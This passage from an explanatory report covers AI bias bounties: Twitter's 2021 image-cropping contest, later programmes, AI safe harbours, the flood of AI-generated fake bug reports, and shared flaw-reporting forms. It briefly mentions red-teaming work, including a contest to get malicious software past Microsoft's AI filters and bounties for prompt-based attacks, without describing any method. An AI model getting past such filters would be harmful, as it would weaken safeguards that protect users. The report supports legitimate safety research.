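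HackerOne put part of this into practice in January 2026 with a safe harbour for good-faith AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026). This could help people who test chatbots. But customers have to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. Adopting the AI safe harbour also does not widen a programme's scope.

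The promise also covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. If the landlord in the door-lock example made it, the vendor could still object to tests of its software. If neither made it, the tenants would have no protection. A voluntary safe harbour helps researchers when a company is willing to have them, but AJL was worried about companies that are not.

The leading AI companies have been working more with outsiders they choose themselves. OpenAI vets applicants to a network of testers and commissions work from its members, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, although questions remain about the evaluators' independence. Commissioned work can remove testers' uncertainty about whether they will be paid,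 but a company that picks its own testers is less likely to get an unwelcome finding.

### How machine-written reports have changed the work

Since 2025, AI tools have made it very easy to write a plausible bug report, even when there is no bug. Fake and low-quality reports have overwhelmed Bugcrowd and the open-source projects curl and Nextcloud, and some organisations have suspended their programmes, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). In January 2026 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports.

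Google followed in October, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a flood of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google had already complained in March about hallucinated bugs. The pause shuts out careful researchers as well as spammers. It lasts until the end of the year, with an update due in early 2027, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*.

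Pay has fallen in at least one large programme. Blizine (2026) reported that HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, had cut its payment for a high-severity bug from $4,429 to $1,009 and for a low-severity one from $597 to $68. By then it had also stopped taking new submissions. HackerOne said it was considering changes to the programme, so AI may be only part of the reason. A researcher with the same chance of success as before would earn less than a quarter as much per hour spent looking for high-severity bugs.

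AI has also become good at finding real flaws. According to Keverenge, Google's AI agents have found bugs that humans missed, including some that had been in code for years. This is good for security, but it probably leaves fewer easy bugs for people to find and makes it more likely that someone with an AI tool will report a given bug first. Beginners stand to lose the most because they tend to start with easy bugs.

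A programme for algorithmic harms would be even easier to flood with invented complaints, because its staff often couldn't reproduce the harm in a report. A company swamped with them might tighten its entry rules, as Kucenko and colleagues warned, and shut out most of the people AJL wants to bring in. A community group that knows its members could check their reports before sending them on, but this is skilled work too, and somebody should pay for it.

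### What to check before joining a programme

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reading the terms before they start work. The most useful questions are these:

- Is the programme still taking reports, and does its scope clearly include the kind of harm the researcher wants to study? Ten of the hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed had had frustrating experiences with imprecise scopes.
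- What does it pay for a duplicate, or for a thorough test that finds nothing? How quickly does it pay, and who settles a dispute about severity?
- Can the company forbid publication, or only delay it, and for how long?
- Does the safe harbour mention AI research, and does it protect the researcher's account as well as ruling out a lawsuit? HackerOne advises that protection should apply before anyone submits a report, that the company alone should not decide what counts as good faith, and that it should not be able to withdraw protection afterwards.
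- Who owns each part of the system? A promise from one company does not bind its suppliers.
- Can the platform use reports to train AI? According to a headline that Blizine carried, HackerOne was updating its terms after bug hunters asked about this.

A programme with good terms may still treat researchers badly, so it also helps to read any reports it has published to see how quickly its staff replied and whether they explained their decisions. A researcher who plans to live on the income has more reason to be cautious. Several of the hunters in Akgul and colleagues' study kept a full-time job rather than rely on bounties.

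## What have bias bounties achieved in practice?

Few organisations have held a bias bounty, and Twitter's 2021 contest is still the best documented. Its entrants found a surprising range of harms in one week. There is much less evidence that any bias bounty has led to a fix.

### The complaints that led to Twitter's contest

In January 2018 Twitter began using software to crop photos for timeline previews. The software predicted which part of a photo people would look at first and cropped around it. Developers train such software on recordings of where people, often college students, look in an image, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*.

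In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests over the weekend. Behr reported for the news site DIGIT that when one test image contained both Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, the preview showed only McConnell. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested the tool before release but should have published how it did so.

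Twitter's machine-learning ethics team then spent four months on a new study of the cropping tool, which found a 4% bias towards white people and an 8% bias towards women. In May 2021 the team published its results and code, and Twitter stopped cropping ordinary photos in its mobile apps, though its website still used the tool. Twitter made this change in response to unpaid complaints, before anyone had offered a prize.

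Kyra Yee, one of the researchers, thought the study was too narrow, partly because it treated race as only Black or white. Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director, proposed a public contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and the team had about four weeks to prepare. The cropping code was already public, which helped reassure colleagues who worried about trade secrets.

### How the contest worked

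The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021, and anyone with a HackerOne account could enter, according to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). Entrants had to go beyond what Twitter's own study found. They described a harm, explained why it mattered, proposed a score for their entry and supplied code so the judges could reproduce the result.

Twitter said it was giving entrants access to its model, and Kucenko and colleagues classify the contest as "open box". The mathematician Paola Lopez disagrees. In *Power and Resistance in the Twitter Bias Discourse*, she writes that entrants could only submit images and receive the model's predictions and suggested crops. This was more convenient than posting photos on Twitter and checking the previews, but it revealed little more about how the model worked. The winner called the limited access a "significant challenge".

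Each type of harm had a base score. Showing that the tool denigrated a group earned 20 points if this could happen with ordinary photos, and 10 if someone had to doctor an image first. Stereotyping and under-representation scored more than psychological or economic harm. The judges then multiplied the base score by factors including severity, the number of people affected, the quality of the argument and evidence, and creativity. The severity factor was highest for harms that affected several marginalised communities or people who belonged to more than one.

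On the last evening the team had eight entries, and by the next morning it had about four times as many. It had less than 48 hours to read and grade them. Four judges made the final decisions: an OpenAI researcher, a fellow at the Ford Foundation, a scientist at a law firm specialising in AI, and Twitter's head of security. They did not always agree with one another or with the team. The team added honourable mentions for entries that raised important problems but had scored too low to win, so the scoring scheme evidently left out some of what its designers valued.

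### What the entrants found

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500. He generated realistic faces with different features and compared the model's predictions for them. The model favoured people who looked slim, young and stereotypically feminine, with smooth skin of a light or warm colour, according to The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021).

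The company HALT AI won $1,000 for second place by showing that the tool sometimes cropped out people who had grey hair or dark skin, or who used wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad won $500 for third place with evidence that the tool favoured Latin script over Arabic. The software engineer Vincenzo di Cicco won $1,000 for the most innovative entry, which showed that the tool favoured emoji with lighter skin. An anonymous entrant won the remaining $1,000 prize, for the most generalizable entry. *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties* (Vanian, 2021) mentions another entrant who found that the tool cropped out people wearing turbans, yarmulkes and hijabs.

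Twitter's bias bounty produced a good return on $7,000. The company's researchers had spent four months studying race and gender bias, and in one week outsiders reported biases involving age, disability, language and religious dress.

The evidence was rough, however. Kulynych said he had not had enough time to be rigorous, but he thought the speed was worth it because harmful software might otherwise stay in use for years while researchers gathered proof. Lopez raises a harder problem, citing other researchers' tests in which a small change to a picture's lighting, background or proportions completely changed which person the cropping tool favoured. A company could therefore run an equally careful test and report that it had found no bias. The company can use an entry like HALT AI's to decide where to look, but it would need further testing to learn how often the harm occurs.

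Kulynych also warned that bounties are less suited to harms a company has designed in, such as those caused by an algorithm that promotes clickbait to keep people reading.

### What the critics said

The Algorithmic Justice League's report credited Twitter's contest with "potentially wide-reaching value". Costanza-Chock told Tech Brew that Twitter had been thoughtful about the criteria, and liked the extra points for explaining how a bias would harm a community. But they said the bonus for the number of people affected was a mistake, because small groups often suffer the worst harms. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, expected the bonus to discourage researchers from studying bias against trans people.

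Suppose two entries each have a base score of 20 and differ only in how many people the harm affects. With invented multipliers of 1.5 for harm to millions of users and 1 for harm to thousands, the entry about millions scores 30 and the other scores 20, even though each person affected suffers equally.

The report contains other criticisms, which Kucenko and colleagues summarise. Twitter did not define some of the terms in its scoring scheme or properly justify the weights. It also did not publish the winners' scores, so outsiders could not see how the judges had applied the scheme, and other organisations had less reason to adopt it. Twitter gave no reward or recognition to the people who had first raised the problem. This last omission is especially hard to defend, because Madland's tweets were public and Chowdhury herself had said that companies get "free labor" from such people.

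The report also described the cropping tool as a fairly safe choice, because users and Twitter's own researchers had already exposed its flaws, its code was public and Twitter had partly withdrawn the tool. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible algorithms, praised the experiment but called the tool "relatively unimportant". The algorithms that choose which posts and adverts people see remained closed. Kayser-Bril also pointed out that about 25 entrants had earned nothing, and attributed the small prizes partly to weak regulation.

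Lopez argues that the contest helped Twitter absorb the criticism. The company could present itself as a leader in finding bias instead of disputing that its tool was biased, while outsiders did much of the work for free. She calls this "counter-resistance". She was more generous in a 2023 Weizenbaum Institute interview, *Addressing the power struggles of combating algorithmic bias*, saying that the ethics team had surely done its best within the company's constraints and that bias bounties might work well if they paid participants adequately.

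Twitter never opened a more important algorithm to a bias bounty, although Chowdhury had hoped to turn the contest into an ongoing programme. A company that had opened a harmless algorithm to win goodwill would have had no reason to go further. But this is weak evidence of Twitter's motives in 2021, because Elon Musk took over the following year and closed the ethics team.

Some of the publicity was harsh, including an NBC News headline that read "Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic". François's reply to nervous companies was that Twitter had run the contest and was fine. That still seems right about this contest, since the headlines caused no obvious lasting damage. It is less reassuring for a company with a biased hiring tool in daily use, which might face lawsuits as well as bad publicity.

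### The programmes that followed

In a survey of bias bounties published in October 2025, Kucenko and colleagues found five programmes that had paid outsiders to find bias in AI, all run by American organisations. Their search ended in November 2024. They searched only in English, so they may have missed some programmes in other countries.

| Programme | What participants worked on | Who could enter | Who ran it | Duration | Prizes |
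|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Its photo-cropping tool | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Twitter, with HackerOne | 1 week | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | 15,000 artificial images of faces | No known restrictions | The organisation itself | 1.5 months | $16,000 |
| US Defense Department, 2024 | An open-source language model | Members of the public in the US | The department, with ConductorAI and Bugcrowd | 1.5 months | $24,000 |
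| Bugcrowd, from 2024 | Customers' language models | Researchers whom Bugcrowd trusts | Bugcrowd | Set by customer | Vary with severity |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Datasets, in three contests | The public, but adults only in one contest | The organisation itself | 1.5 to 2 months each | $9,900 to $10,000 each |

Twitter and Bias Buccaneers let participants publish their findings after a delay. Kucenko and colleagues could not determine the publication rules for the other three bounties, although secrecy was one of the main concerns in the Algorithmic Justice League's report.

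Bias Buccaneers was a nonprofit founded by organisers of Twitter's contest. Its first contest asked participants to build a model that labelled faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age group, and scored entries partly on whether the model was equally accurate for different groups. This gave participants useful practice in building fairer software, but no way to report harm from a product in use. The founders told OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation, that they had "soft commitments" for at least two more bounties in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues found no trace of those bounties or of the first contest's winners.

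The Defense Department's contest was closer to what the report described. Participants, who did not need to code, chatted with a language model and looked for answers that discriminated against legally protected groups. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize after finding that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to treat senior officers as men. The second and third prizes were $5,000 and $2,000. Everyone who passed a qualifying stage was to get $250, which slightly addressed the complaint that losers work for free. The remaining $8,000 in the budget would cover 32 of these payments. The department had announced a second contest, but Kucenko and colleagues could not find it.

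Bugcrowd's programme is a private service. The customer decides what to test, for how long and how to reward Bugcrowd's researchers, who earn more for finding more severe biases. The privacy might appeal to a company that fears bad headlines, but the public may never learn what the researchers found or whether the company fixed it.

Chowdhury leads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, which announced ten bias bounties with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The first, in May 2024, had nine small contests about harmful output from language models. Only three, offering $3,300 of the $9,900 in prizes, were about bias, and the rest were about false or misleading answers. In the second, participants built software to recognise extremist propaganda in images. The third, held with the Indian Forest Service, was about choosing where to plant trees, and people could enter by writing an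 essay on bias and fairness in such choices.

### Who won, and who never took part

Kucenko and colleagues looked up the bounty winners and found that most had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Twitter's winners included a doctoral student in computer science and a machine-learning engineer. The winners of Humane Intelligence's second contest worked in fields such as security engineering, quantum computing and business analytics. Its third contest, which had an essay option, also had a winner with a background in ecology and sustainable development.

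We can't tell from these backgrounds whether other people entered and lost or never entered, though Twitter's organisers said that some of their entrants had no expertise in machine learning. Organisers need to change the scoring if non-programmers enter and lose, or recruit them and perhaps pay for their time if they stay away.

Some evidence suggests that human judgement adds to technical skill. Globus-Harris and colleagues, whose software checks whether a participant has improved a model for a particular group, tried their method with 83 students in 36 teams. Teams that combined their own analysis of the data with automated methods did better than those that relied on algorithms alone. But the participants were students, so the trial provides little evidence about how people without technical training would do.

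Companies have been harder to recruit than participants. In January 2022 HackerOne said that "a handful" of its customers were exploring bounties for flaws in AI, according to Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms*. The market research firm Forrester predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or something similar that year. But Kucenko and colleagues found that Twitter was still the only company to have held a bias bounty for its own AI tool. They might have missed private bounties, but those do little to encourage other companies to follow.

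The British government and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have both recommended bias bounties. However, a company may worry that holding one looks like an admission of bias, or that large prizes will attract people who submit false reports after a superficial check.

### Humane Intelligence moves to Zindi

Humane Intelligence has run bias bounties since the survey. It closed its last self-hosted bounty in November 2025 and began moving the programme to Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, in 2026. It expects the move to cut costs and bring in more people without advanced degrees. It also plans to standardise its scoring and release more results under open licences.

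In a contest on Zindi, participants look for gaps in Overture Maps, a set of digital maps, by comparing them with public data on roads, buildings and critical facilities across the United States. They then check whether the gaps fall in socially vulnerable areas, on tribal lands, or in places exposed to heat, wildfire or drought. Beginners can start with one of four prepared regions. The contest also tests software by Humane Intelligence and Zindi that automatically scores every submission for bias.

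Automatic scoring would have saved Twitter's team a weekend of rushed judging. It should also be more consistent than a panel of judges, and participants could learn exactly how they had scored if the organisers published the formula. But it depends on being able to measure the harm, and the distress of a trans person whom a body scanner flags as a threat is much harder to measure than the number of missing roads. If the contest runs on a platform for data scientists, people with technical backgrounds may also keep winning, however welcoming the rules are.

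### What the large AI developers pay for

AI companies run bounties mostly for problems other than bias. Writing about Twitter's contest, Vanian also described one by Microsoft and Nvidia that offered gift cards and other prizes for getting malicious software or scam emails past Microsoft's AI filters. That contest would make the filters more secure, but it didn't test whether they treated some people unfairly.

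The same division persists at newer AI developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al., June 2026), which compared 12 reporting systems, lists Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, OpenAI's on Bugcrowd and Google's AI bounty as accepting vulnerabilities, a term security professionals mostly use for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Each programme covers only the company's own systems. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt-based attack and sends complaints about a model's content to other channels. OpenAI has a separate form for reporting harmful content.

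So none of the three is a bias bounty, and someone with evidence that a chatbot gives worse career advice to women cannot rely on being paid for it. All three allow some form of public disclosure, which is better than the secrecy the Algorithmic Justice League feared. Only Anthropic's accepts anonymous reports.

### A shared form for reporting flaws

Even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues found that many didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting systems, and that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Some researchers post what they find on social media instead. The systems also classify harms differently, so a report written for one may not fit another.

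Four of the 12 systems had no arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, so someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to fill in a separate form for each. Some reports also carry a legal risk, because it can be a crime to possess or send child sexual abuse material, even to report it. Only one of the 12, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this.

Researchers could use the short form that Longpre and colleagues propose to report security holes, other hazards and incidents that have already caused harm. Their definition of a flaw includes behaviour that breaks an unwritten policy and has undesirable effects, so it could include bias. The finished report is machine-readable, and researchers who don't want the system to pass it on can download it and send it themselves. The partners that have agreed to receive reports include Hugging Face, which hosts AI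 models, and CERT, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws.

Longpre and colleagues developed the form with advice from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, and asked security researchers to try it on real flaws they had found. Companies are therefore more likely to be able to use the reports. But the people consulted were mostly academics, developers and specialists in security or AI incidents. A tenant locked out by a face recognition system might need different questions, and help answering them.

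FLARE-AI delivers reports but does not pay for them. The organisers of a bias bounty could use it to receive entries and share them with every company concerned, but they would still have to find prize money and judges.
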